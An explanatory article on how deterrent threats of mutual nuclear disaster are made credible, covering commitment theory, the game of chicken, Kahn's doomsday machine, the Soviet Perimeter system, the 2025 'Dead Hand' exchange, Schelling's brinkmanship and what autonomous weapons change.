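# Automatic retaliation and deliberately created risk as ways to make deterrent threats credible

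## Why threats of mutual disaster are hard to believe

Deterrence is the use of a threat to prevent an action. Most deterrent threats are easy to believe, since a country that threatens to shoot at invaders would probably shoot at them anyway. But when two hostile states can each destroy the other, each has good reason to doubt that its opponent would carry out a threat of nuclear war, because doing so would ruin the opponent too. From the 1950s onward, strategists, several of them economists, looked for ways to make such threats believable. Two of their proposals still shape the debate, including the newer debate about autonomous weapons. One is to leave retaliation to a mechanism that is certain to carry it out. The other is to create a real chance of a war that neither side fully controls.

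Suppose a nuclear-armed state, the guarantor, has promised to protect an ally. A rival, the challenger, is considering a limited attack, such as seizing one of the ally's border provinces. The guarantor warns that it will respond with nuclear war. But the challenger has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, so the guarantor cannot protect itself by striking first. If the challenger attacks anyway, the guarantor must either let it keep the province or start a nuclear war that exposes the guarantor's own cities to retaliation.

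The United States was in roughly this position over Western Europe during the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, the classic account of the problem, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. He took the national border as a rough dividing line. A government can expect others to believe that it will defend its own territory, but it has to work to convince them that it will defend other countries.

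Second-strike capability made threats of mutual disaster harder to believe. *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes (Slantchev, 2014), recounts how the two superpowers dispersed their bombers, hardened their missile silos, put warheads on submarines and agreed by treaty not to build defences against missiles. A surprise attack then gained the attacker nothing, which calmed crises. But a guarantor could no longer carry out its threat and survive.

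### Credibility, and who has to move first

A threat's credibility is how likely its target thinks the threatened harm is if it defies the threat. The side making the threat can therefore be sincere and still fail to deter if the target doubts it.

In Slantchev's notes, leaving things as they are is worth 0 to each side, winning the dispute is worth 1, giving way is worth −1, and mutual disaster is worth −5 to each side. A value of −5 is very mild for nuclear war, and a larger loss only makes the problem worse. Once the province has fallen, the guarantor can accept the loss, at −1, or start the war, at −5, so it accepts the loss. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it expects to gain 1 by attacking, and it attacks. The warning made no difference because it didn't change the choice the guarantor would face after the attack.

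If the challenger already holds the province, the guarantor needs compellence, Schelling's word for using a threat to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. This is usually harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter can prepare its response and wait, for years if necessary, for the other side to move first, but a state that wants to compel generally has to start something itself, set a deadline, and be able to bear what it has started until the other side yields. In 1962 American warnings failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and President Kennedy then had to get them removed. The naval blockade was attractive partly because, once the American ships were in place, the Soviet captains had to make the next move.

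Both kinds of threat need an assurance that the punishment won't follow if the challenger complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only a person who believes that standing still will prevent the shot. A challenger that expects nuclear war whatever it does has no reason to hold back and some reason to strike first.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The guarantor needs a commitment, a step taken beforehand that removes or penalises the option of not carrying out the threat. The term is also used more loosely for any costly display of resolve. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of display, and most later work has adopted the distinction. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters or rivals at home will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they incur the costs upfront,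 for instance by mobilising troops.

Public promises and spending on mobilisation make a threat credible in different ways. A president who swears on television to defend an ally loses nothing if the challenger stays away, but loses a great deal by abandoning the ally after an attack. Money already spent on mobilisation is gone whatever happens next, so by itself it does not make war more attractive relative to giving way. It makes the threat more believable because a state that cared little about the ally would not have spent it.

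In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon was puzzled that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real crisis. This may be partly because real measures rarely fit only one kind of signal. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive afterwards. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, included both effects in one model and found that bluffing became possible again.

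In the numbers above, the guarantor loses 1 by backing down and 5 by going to war, so the penalty for backing down has to exceed 4 before the guarantor prefers war. The prospect of losing an election might be enough in a quarrel over fishing rights, but it hardly compares with losing the country's cities in a nuclear war. Damage to the country's reputation adds to the penalty. Schelling argued that American commitments depended on one another, because a retreat from Berlin would teach Soviet leaders to disbelieve American threats everywhere else. But a reputation is useful only if there is a long future in which to use it, and a full nuclear war would destroy most of that future. Penalties therefore look too small to make the threat credible unless the threatened war is also much smaller. The remaining alternatives are to make backing down impossible or to threaten something less than certain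 disaster.

### The game of chicken

Removing one's own options sounds perverse, and the game of chicken is the standard way to show why it can pay. Two drivers race toward each other. The one who swerves is humiliated, and if neither swerves both die. Each wants to hold course if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will not. Slantchev's figures have this structure when both sides choose at the same moment (the guarantor's result comes first in each pair):

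| | Challenger backs down | Challenger escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantor backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guarantor escalates** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

If neither side can commit itself, one stable outcome is for each to escalate with a probability of one in five. Neither side then has a reason to change, because escalating and backing down have the same average payoff of −0.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 for escalating and −0.2 × 1 for backing down). Both sides escalate, causing disaster, 4% of the time. Slantchev regards this as the sensible prediction for a real crisis, though the game has two other stable outcomes, in which one side always escalates and the other always backs down.

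If the guarantor burns its bridge first, in plain view, it can no longer back down. The challenger then gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it does not, so it yields. By destroying one of its own options, the guarantor raises its expected result from −0.2 to 1. Schelling (1960) made this paradox the centre of his theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*. For example, a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision.

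The trick works only if the other driver sees the commitment, believes it is irreversible, and has not already made the same one. If both commit, both get −5. Since the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both sides have a reason to hurry. Slantchev's notes describe July 1914 in these terms. Russian and German mobilisation plans were nearly impossible to reverse once under way, each government feared the other's head start, and measures that might have worked as threats led both into war.

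### Ellsberg's four techniques

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) is the printed version of a lecture on the logic of coercion that Daniel Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. It describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can then punish the victim or not. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so every such threat starts out implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways of making it plausible enough.

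The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, as in the game of chicken. Sometimes a law can do this instead of a machine. *The Art of Commitment* cites a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack, even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

A party can make its threat more believable by putting up a forfeit, something it will lose if it backs down. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Paying any more would now leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or less to sell to him. However, the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet. The tied-hands strategy has a similar weakness, because voters might forgive a leader for backing down.

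The guarantor can leave the challenger unsure whether carrying out the threat would be rational. A challenger that does not know the guarantor's values cannot complete the backward reasoning described above. Schelling mentions a devious version in which the threatener pretends to hold the mistaken belief that carrying out the threat would do it little harm.

A threatener can also make such a threat believable by seeming irrational, or by being irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford published by InvestSMART, describes an elderly woman who put a glass of clear liquid on a bank counter in December 1958, with a note threatening to throw acid at the teller. Throwing it would have gained her only a longer sentence, but the teller handed over the money. At her second robbery, the glass was found to contain tap water. Governments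 find it harder to seem irrational. Richard Nixon wanted Moscow and Hanoi to think he was out of control, but according to Slantchev this did not work. Schelling thought a country with America's defence budget ought to be able to buy something "a little less idiosyncratic" than guesses about a president's temper.

A threatener can change what it will do when the time comes by binding itself to carry out the threat, or by arranging to forfeit something if it doesn't. Raising doubts about its values or sanity affects only what the victim believes, so a victim who stops doubting has the same reason as before to disbelieve the threat.

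### Two remedies

Automatic retaliation is the extreme form of binding, in which a mechanism carries out the response once a set trigger is met, with no further human decision. The fictional doomsday machine is the pure case. In the example, the guarantor would never face the choice between −1 and −5. Nikita Khrushchev at least talked as if Soviet retaliation would work this way, telling the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Slantchev points out that a sensor quick enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a satellite falling out of orbit, and a fully automatic system would then start a war by mistake.

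Manufactured risk is a chance of disaster that one side deliberately creates, shares with its opponent and does not fully control. Using it is called brinkmanship, which Schelling compared to rocking a boat that might tip over. The guarantor has to persuade the challenger that the crisis could slide into nuclear war and that the guarantor is willing to run that risk. It no longer has to persuade anyone that it would choose nuclear war. A modest chance of disaster may be enough. With the numbers above, an attack is not worthwhile if the challenger thinks that chance is higher than one in six.

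Real arrangements can combine automatic retaliation with deliberately created risk. The small American garrison in West Berlin was a trip wire, a force placed so that an attack on it would draw its owner into a larger war. Its 7,000 soldiers were too few to hold the city, but Washington could not have ignored their deaths, so American involvement was close to automatic. No one could predict what would have followed, and *The Art of Commitment* treats the danger of events getting out of control as part of the threat.

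### Where autonomous weapons come in

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Specialists classify weapons by what a person still does while the weapon is running. With a human "in the loop", the weapon may find a target but does not fire until someone approves that engagement, so it is not autonomous by this definition. With a human "on the loop", it fires on its own unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, and the veto is less useful the less time the supervisor has. With a human "out of the loop", no one approves the attack or can veto it.

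These describe control over single engagements, not automatic retaliation, though each removes some of the hesitation a challenger might count on. A drone that chooses its own targets may still need a president's order to launch, and that president faces the same −1 and −5 as before.

Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can show its opponent what the system will do, which is difficult with opaque software and secret capabilities. But autonomy may also weaken assurance, because the opponent may come to doubt that anyone could call the system off and so no longer see compliance as safe.

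Someone judging a claim that autonomy makes a threat credible can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the response really automatic, or can somebody still stop it after the trigger?
2. If the threat rests on risk instead, is the risk real, and is it outside the leaders' control?
3. What do the numbers say? The response probability is the chance that disaster follows if the target defies the threat. The accident probability is the chance that it follows even though the target complies. A proposal can raise both.
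4. What does this particular weapon do once someone switches it on, and which decisions does it leave to people?
5. What does the evidence from experiments and wargames show about how people respond to such threats?

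## Checking whether a response is really automatic

For automatic retaliation to deter the challenger, five conditions have to hold:

1. The guarantor defines a trigger in advance, such as the arrival of foreign troops in the ally's border province. If the trigger is vague, the challenger can take the province in small steps that never clearly count as an attack, or set off the response without realising that it has crossed a line.
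2. Sensors detect the trigger and nothing else. If they miss the attack, the challenger keeps the province unpunished. If they mistake a harmless event for an attack, war follows even though the challenger has complied.
3. A mechanism carries out the response, even if the attack has damaged it. Otherwise the challenger can escape punishment by first destroying the launchers or cutting their communications.
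4. Nobody can stop the response after the trigger. Anyone who can stop it is back with the choice between losing the province and starting a nuclear war, and the challenger will expect that person to give up the province.
5. The challenger knows all this before it decides. If it finds out afterwards, the machine destroys both countries without ever having had a chance to deter.

Most of these conditions apply to any deterrent. A president with an ordinary nuclear arsenal also needs a clear red line, working radars, missiles that survive an attack and an opponent who has heard the warning. Automatic retaliation differs in that nobody can stop it, so the first thing to check when someone calls a system automatic is whether a person could still intervene.

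Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threatener usually has to say it *will* act. A threatener that says only that it *may* act admits that it may not, and therefore that it has kept the power to decide. This weakens the threat because the opponent can then guess how the threatener will choose. If the opponent goes ahead and nothing happens, it also learns that the threatener prefers to do nothing when the choice is clear. Schelling made an exception for deliberately created risk.

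### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research organisation RAND, described a device that would meet all five conditions. Air Force Magazine reprinted the description as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would protect it from attack, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. The computer would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought this looked like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing his own population.

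Kahn then tried to adapt the machine to deter lesser provocations, which is the problem a guarantor faces. In this version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, a computer would follow world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code listing in detail every act forbidden to the Soviet Union. Any violation would cause the machine to end the world. But the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. The two countries would then be like drivers in a game of chicken who have both committed themselves not to swerve.

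Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable (Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). The doomsday machine does very well on the first four, and its safety from accidents depends on its sensors and code. But it cannot be both inexorable and controllable, because it is inexorable only if nobody can call it off.

Kahn accepted that a doomsday machine maximised the chance that deterrence would work. He rejected it mainly because a planner also has to consider what happens if deterrence fails, and a failure here "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He did not think giving leaders a reliable switch would help, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

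Kahn had been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for the device, but almost everyone he spoke to found it unacceptable. He judged that most decision-makers would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. According to Wohlstetter's compendium, people disliked even much smaller risks of this kind, and most of those asked preferred a force that a clever attack could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war. Schelling was interested in commitments that cut off one's own retreat, but he wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that he also wanted forces that could wait when the warning lights came on.

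This revulsion makes the machine less likely to exist and less credible as a threat. If nearly every official would refuse to build one, an opponent has good reason to doubt a government that says it has.

Stanley Kubrick discussed the machine with Kahn and used it in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Ellsberg retells the plot in a book excerpt published by WTTW. The Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet told the world. A rogue American commander sends bombers without the president's authority, and a single bomb sets the machine off. Dr. Strangelove explains that such a machine is convincing because it "rules out human meddling". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote this line in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their analysis of automated nuclear threats.

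Even a perfectly certain response deters only those who control the attack and care about the consequences. The film is usually taken to show that a secret machine cannot deter, but announcing the machine might not have prevented the attack either. The American president did not want the attack, and the commander who did might have ignored the announcement.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest thing to a real doomsday machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system that many writers call Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary on the journalist David Hoffman's website, says that the Soviet Union first drew up a fully automatic design, then had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic version that left the decision to three duty officers in a bunker deep underground.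 Some writers use the name Dead Hand only for the abandoned design, and claims about "Dead Hand" often confuse the two designs. The Independent's review of Hoffman's book, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, uses the name for the abandoned design and dates the introduction of Perimeter to 1985.

The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair brought the system to public attention in a newspaper article in October 1993. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would send a radio station part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles. Until then the station could launch nothing. Its equipment would then monitor for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If it detected both, it would form a launch order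 and transmit it to special rockets hundreds of miles away. These would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could launch without help from their crews.

The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a communications rocket. The rocket relayed it in flight to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable.

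The check for contact with the leadership guards against some false alarms. Andrew Imbrie and Ben Buchanan explain it in a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. If the sensors indicated an attack, the system would test its links to the General Staff and stay dormant if they were active. The launch decision would pass to a junior officer in the bunker only if the links were silent.

It is much less clear what that officer could do. Blair says a small team merely performs "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic, whereas Hoffman, Imbrie and Buchanan say the people in the bunker decide whether to launch. Former Soviet officials also contradict one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, saying in 1992 that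 the system was in place. He said that light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure would together trigger it, and that nobody would need to push a button. When his interviewer asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

Nine months later the missile specialist Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that it had never been built. According to Surikov, General Korobushin himself had persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, to reject it. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet Union had explored such systems but halted the work because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal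 U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger was deployed.

The summaries of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews rest on notes, and both men were recalling events from years before, so neither account is conclusive. Most likely, the communications rockets entered service but the trigger that needed no human decision did not. The 1984 test shows the rockets worked, and Burr and Savranskaya say a manually activated system could launch them. This fits the accounts of Surikov, Danilevich and Hoffman, though it means Korobushin was wrong or was boasting to a former enemy.

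The Kirkus review of Hoffman's book reports that the Soviet commanders who wanted full automation worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. If the reconciliation is right, the leadership accepted that risk rather than give up human control.

### What Perimeter was for

Blair presents Perimeter as a means of assured retaliation, a way to stop a sudden strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. Another account, also from Hoffman, describes it as a way to avoid a hasty launch. A post on the website Daily Kos, *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009), quotes an explanation of what a Soviet leader could do if told that missiles were six or ten minutes away. Instead of ordering an immediate launch, he could switch on Perimeter and pass the decision to the officers in the bunker. They had a checklist of three conditions: the system was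 on, the lines to the leadership were dead, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If the warning was false, no bombs would fall, and the officers would have no grounds to launch.

These accounts are compatible. A leader who is confident that retaliation will follow his death can wait, so assured retaliation may reduce the pressure to fire on a false warning. The system could also make an error of its own, and RAND treats a false indication by Dead Hand as one of three paths to an inadvertent nuclear war. In both accounts, though, the system's purpose is not to convince Washington of anything.

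Perimeter's secrecy matters because a commitment, in Schelling and Ellsberg's sense, works only if the other side sees it. Blair's article appeared almost nine years after the test, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. American officials confirmed key details for him, so parts of the government may have known more than the public. But to the extent that Soviet secrecy succeeded, Perimeter made retaliation more likely without making the threat more credible, since it could not further deter an American president who had never heard of it.

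The officer in the bunker can still refuse, so the response isn't automatic. This is a less serious defect than the secrecy, because the decision no longer rests with the leader the attacker expected to back down. One of the ideas about credibility that Schelling listed in 1960 was to give the means of retaliation to the people with the strongest resolve. An officer with a checklist and no superior left to consult might be such a person, but he might also refuse, because by the time he has to decide, retaliation can no longer protect his country.

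A system of this kind is better described as delegation than as automation. Blair points out that the United States had its own version with less machinery. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. If Perimeter counts as a partial commitment, its sensors and rockets are not the reason, because the American arrangement would count as one too.

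Perimeter is also limited in what it could deter, even with full publicity, because its trigger is a nuclear attack that silences the leadership. A state could seize a border province or send arms to an enemy without triggering it.

### The "Dead Hand" exchange of 2025

The system was public knowledge by 2025. In November 2018 the Russian news agency Interfax had reported its modernisation, and a blog on Russian defence policy discussed the report in a post titled *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council and a former president, could therefore mention the system and expect readers to understand.

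President Trump had shortened Russia's deadline to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine or face sanctions. Medvedev called this a step towards war, and Trump replied that the "failed former President" should watch his words, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). On Thursday 31 July Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be" (translated by the German broadcaster DW). The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words.

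The American navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved, according to a Reuters report cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025). On 4 August, while Trump's deadline still stood, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, urged caution with nuclear rhetoric and said American submarines were always on alert anyway, according to Shelton's *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025).

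In this episode, a Russian official used Dead Hand as a public threat, and the immediate American answer was a threat in return rather than a visible concession. Jyri Lavikainen of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs thinks that answer was deliberate. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia* (2025), he writes that Trump's careful wording suggests that advisers helped write the statement and that its aim was to discourage Russian nuclear threats. He also thinks the change in the submarines' posture was too small for Russia to need to respond.

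Medvedev's remark about Russia's automatic retaliation system is not evidence about whether automatic retaliation makes threats credible. Trump did not identify the remark that had prompted his order, or say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons (The Moscow Times, 2025), and Medvedev had made other provocative statements in the same quarrel. Medvedev did not say that anyone had switched the system on, and he could not speak for the Russian state. Peskov stressed that Putin's position was the definitive one, according to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025). Economic sanctions also would not set off a system that waits for nuclear explosions. Medvedev was reminding Trump that Russia could retaliate against a nuclear attack, which Trump had no reason to doubt.

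### Overrides and partial belief

A response can be automatic even though people design the system and switch it on, provided they do so before the challenger chooses whether to attack. Every commitment begins with a choice, and a driver who disables his own brakes is no less committed for having done it freely. But if people keep a way to override the system, the guarantor can reconsider after the attack.

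A challenger could also easily suspect a hidden override and struggle to rule it out, since any sensible government would want one and could conceal it. Schwartz and Horowitz add that leaders dislike giving up control, and that a state would be very unlikely to show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. To protect the system, the guarantor therefore has to withhold the evidence the challenger needs to believe in it. If automation does bring an advantage, states will also be tempted to claim they have automated their response when they haven't.

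Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the challenger does not have to be certain that a response is automatic. It may find the claim plausible if the other side is losing a war and desperate, or is an autocracy that distrusts its own officers. Leaders can stake their reputations on a public statement that the system is on, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm it. The idea is also not far-fetched, since some people advocate building such systems. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, for example, proposed an American dead hand in 2019. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments in Britain, describing a threat as automated had modest and somewhat inconsistent effects.

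If the earlier threshold of a one in six chance of war is right, the challenger may not need to be very confident that the response is automatic. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its attack will meet the trigger, a 90% chance that the sensors will then detect it, and a 90% chance that the mechanism will work. The chance of all three is about 73%. The challenger is deterred if it also sees at least a 23% chance that nobody can stop the machine, even if it expects the guarantor to use any hidden override that exists.

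The same arithmetic also helps an ordinary threat. If a challenger sees a one in six chance that a president would choose to retaliate, attacking already gains it nothing on average. The machine deserves credit only for how much it raises the challenger's estimate of the chance of retaliation, which may be very little if the challenger thinks the announcement is a bluff.

A challenger's partial belief that a response is automatic is also fragile, because the guarantor already knows whether an off switch exists and a defector could reveal it. If the challenger learns that there is a switch, the threat's credibility depends on whether the challenger believes the person holding it would let the retaliation go ahead.

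## Checking whether a risk of war is real and outside the leaders' control

A guarantor that cannot make its retaliation automatic can still threaten the challenger with a risk of war that neither of them fully controls. Schelling set out this idea in chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, as an exception to his rule that a threatener should say it will act, not that it may. A threatener that only partly controls the choice can truthfully say that war may or may not follow, and that "even I can't be altogether sure".

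The uncertainty has to come from outside the threatener's control, and Schelling listed many possible sources, including false alarms and mechanical failures. Somebody might panic, go mad or make mischief, or a third country might interfere. One government might misread the other's intentions, or correctly see that the other has misread its own. Schelling also thought that even an orderly government with level-headed leaders could not fully predict what it would do in a crisis. The outcome may depend on who happens to be in the room, whether a particular study is ready, or how forceful one adviser is. An officer with delegated authority may make part of the decision, and may not choose what the president would have chosen.

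These dangers grow in a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose the challenger seizes the border province and the guarantor puts its bombers on alert. The guarantor may be no more willing than before to choose nuclear war, but war by mistake is now more likely, and the challenger could have avoided that by not seizing the province. The guarantor may not intend the alert as a threat, since it would want its bombers ready anyway.

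A threat that creates only a risk of war can stay credible even if the challenger ignores it and nothing happens. A challenger that runs a 5% risk of war and avoids war learns almost nothing, because that was the likely result all along, whereas a government that promises certain retaliation and then does nothing exposes its bluff. Schelling compared running such a risk to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one round is no reason to think the game is safe.

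### The slope and the trip wires

Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than as a cliff edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Someone on the slope might slip despite trying not to, and would drag down anyone on the same rope. The slope is also uneven, so neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell how much more dangerous the next step is.

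His example of the rocking boat works the same way. The threat "Row, or I'll tip us both out" is not believable, but rocking the boat immediately exposes both people in it to a small chance of drowning.

This led Schelling to propose treating troops stationed abroad as a series of trip wires, rather than the usual single wire that either sets off all-out war or fails completely. Each wire is tied to a chance mechanism, and the daily probability of war rises as the invader moves from one wire to the next. Western troops in Europe could therefore help to deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose the battle. The attacker would lose soldiers and equipment, and the fighting would also create a chance of a much larger war, whoever was winning.

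The side losing a limited war may therefore prefer to keep the risk of all-out war moderately above zero, rather than as low as possible, so that its opponent has a reason to stop. Schelling said that, in his own opinion, the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

Threatening a risk of war also leaves the guarantor better off if it has misjudged the challenger. For example, the challenger may have gone too far to stop, or may be unable to restrain its allies. A guarantor that has promised all-out war must then start one or show that it was bluffing. If it has threatened a 1 in 20 chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 19 in 20 chance of avoiding war. But a smaller risk is also less frightening, which limits how small the guarantor can make it.

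### The roulette box

Schelling's purest example is a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly provoke total war. Once a day the wheel spins, and if the wrong combination comes up, war begins. The owner tells the Soviet leaders the exact odds and shows them that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it.

The risk accumulates for as long as the box runs. Schelling mentions a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week that the enemy fails to comply. The chance of getting through one such week is 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* weeks is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that war has begun by then is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% after 10 weeks and about 41% after 52. Larger weekly risks accumulate much faster:

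| Weeks until the challenger complies | 1% a week | 5% a week | 50% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 99.9% |
| 52 | 40.7% | 93.1% | almost 100% |

These figures assume a constant weekly risk. In a real crisis, the risk would change as forces went on alert or leaders grew tired, and nobody would know how large it was.

The table also shows why compellence favours small risks. A deterrent threat does no damage as long as the other side complies, so making it larger than necessary may be wasteful but doesn't defeat its purpose. A compellent threat often has to start doing harm first. In Schelling's image, a soldier who wants to force the enemy to retreat has to set fire to the grass behind him while the wind blows towards them. Compliance then takes time, and if the challenger needs four weeks to withdraw its army, a box with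 a 50% weekly risk would probably start the war while the troops were still leaving. If the guarantor had already made disaster certain, the challenger would have nothing to gain by giving way.

Schelling also described a less abstract version, in which a European country with a modest nuclear force wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Moscow would not believe a threat to attack Soviet cities, because carrying it out would be suicidal. So the country sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a nuclear weapon that will explode at a random place unless the Soviets shoot it down. This creates a growing danger of a war that neither side wants, and the Soviet Union can end the danger by leaving Hungary. Schelling meant this as an analogy for milder measures, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin if the Soviets blocked the roads.

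In a footnote about the box, he wrote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is. An enemy who knows that the owner cannot stop the box has less reason to test the owner's intentions in a war of nerves, which would prolong the danger for both.

Slantchev's figures can be used to show how much this matters. Suppose the challenger already holds the province. Keeping it is worth 1, giving it back is worth −1, and war is worth −5. The box carries a 1% risk of war each week, and an extra week in the province has no value in itself. If nobody can stop the box, holding out for a week and then giving way is worth −1.04 on average, against −1 for giving way at once, so the challenger should withdraw immediately. If the guarantor can switch the box off, holding out for another week is worthwhile if the challenger sees more than about a 2% chance that the guarantor will do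 so that week. The guarantor may also be hoping that the challenger will give way, and the two could go on like this for months.

Automatic retaliation and manufactured risk can therefore be combined, because automaticity determines who decides what happens after the threat begins, not how likely disaster is. With Kahn's doomsday machine, nobody can intervene and disaster is nearly certain once the trigger is met. Nobody can intervene with the roulette box either, but disaster is unlikely in any given week. In a limited war, leaders can intervene at many points and disaster is still possible. A guarantor could also connect the box to sensors that started it only when foreign troops entered the province, so that the automatic response would be a risk of disaster.

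### Announcements, motives and background risk

Schelling set two conditions for using risk in this way. The first is that a government has to raise the risk by doing something that leaves everyone a little less sure that the war can be kept under control, such as introducing a new weapon, widening the area of fighting or taking on a headstrong ally. It cannot raise the risk just by telling the enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

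The political scientist Janice Gross Stein did not consider Russia's war in Ukraine a fair test of Schelling's strategy because, she wrote, Russia had made only veiled verbal threats and had given up no control. Her argument appears in a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. Many people took President Putin's order in February 2022 to put nuclear weapons on alert as a threat against Western interference, as Weiner (2023) notes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. But Stein wrote that Russia had not actually put its strategic nuclear forces on alert or taken tactical weapons out of storage. She also pointed out that President Biden had ruled out sending American forces before the invasion began, so keeping them out may not have required an explicit threat.

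The second condition is that the uncertainty must not be about the threatener's own motives. Schelling thought that keeping the enemy guessing about retaliation, as strategists sometimes recommend, would look like a bluff if the threatener remained free to decide. It is different if a guarantor has so many troops in and around the country it protects that it doesn't know whether it could stay out of a fight. In a RAND paper quoted by Stein, Schelling says the enemy can't predict such a response because it is unpredictable "even to us". A practical test is whether the leader could privately predict the response. If so, the leader is only keeping a secret, as when a leader pretends to be mad.

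Schelling's argument also requires the risk to rise when the opponent attacks and fall when the opponent backs down. Many real nuclear dangers do not meet this requirement. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not pass the warning on as a real attack, and Weiner thinks another officer probably would have done so and started a nuclear war. That danger was real and outside the leaders' control, but neither side could have ended it by giving way in a particular dispute, so it added to the probability of an accident without giving either side leverage.

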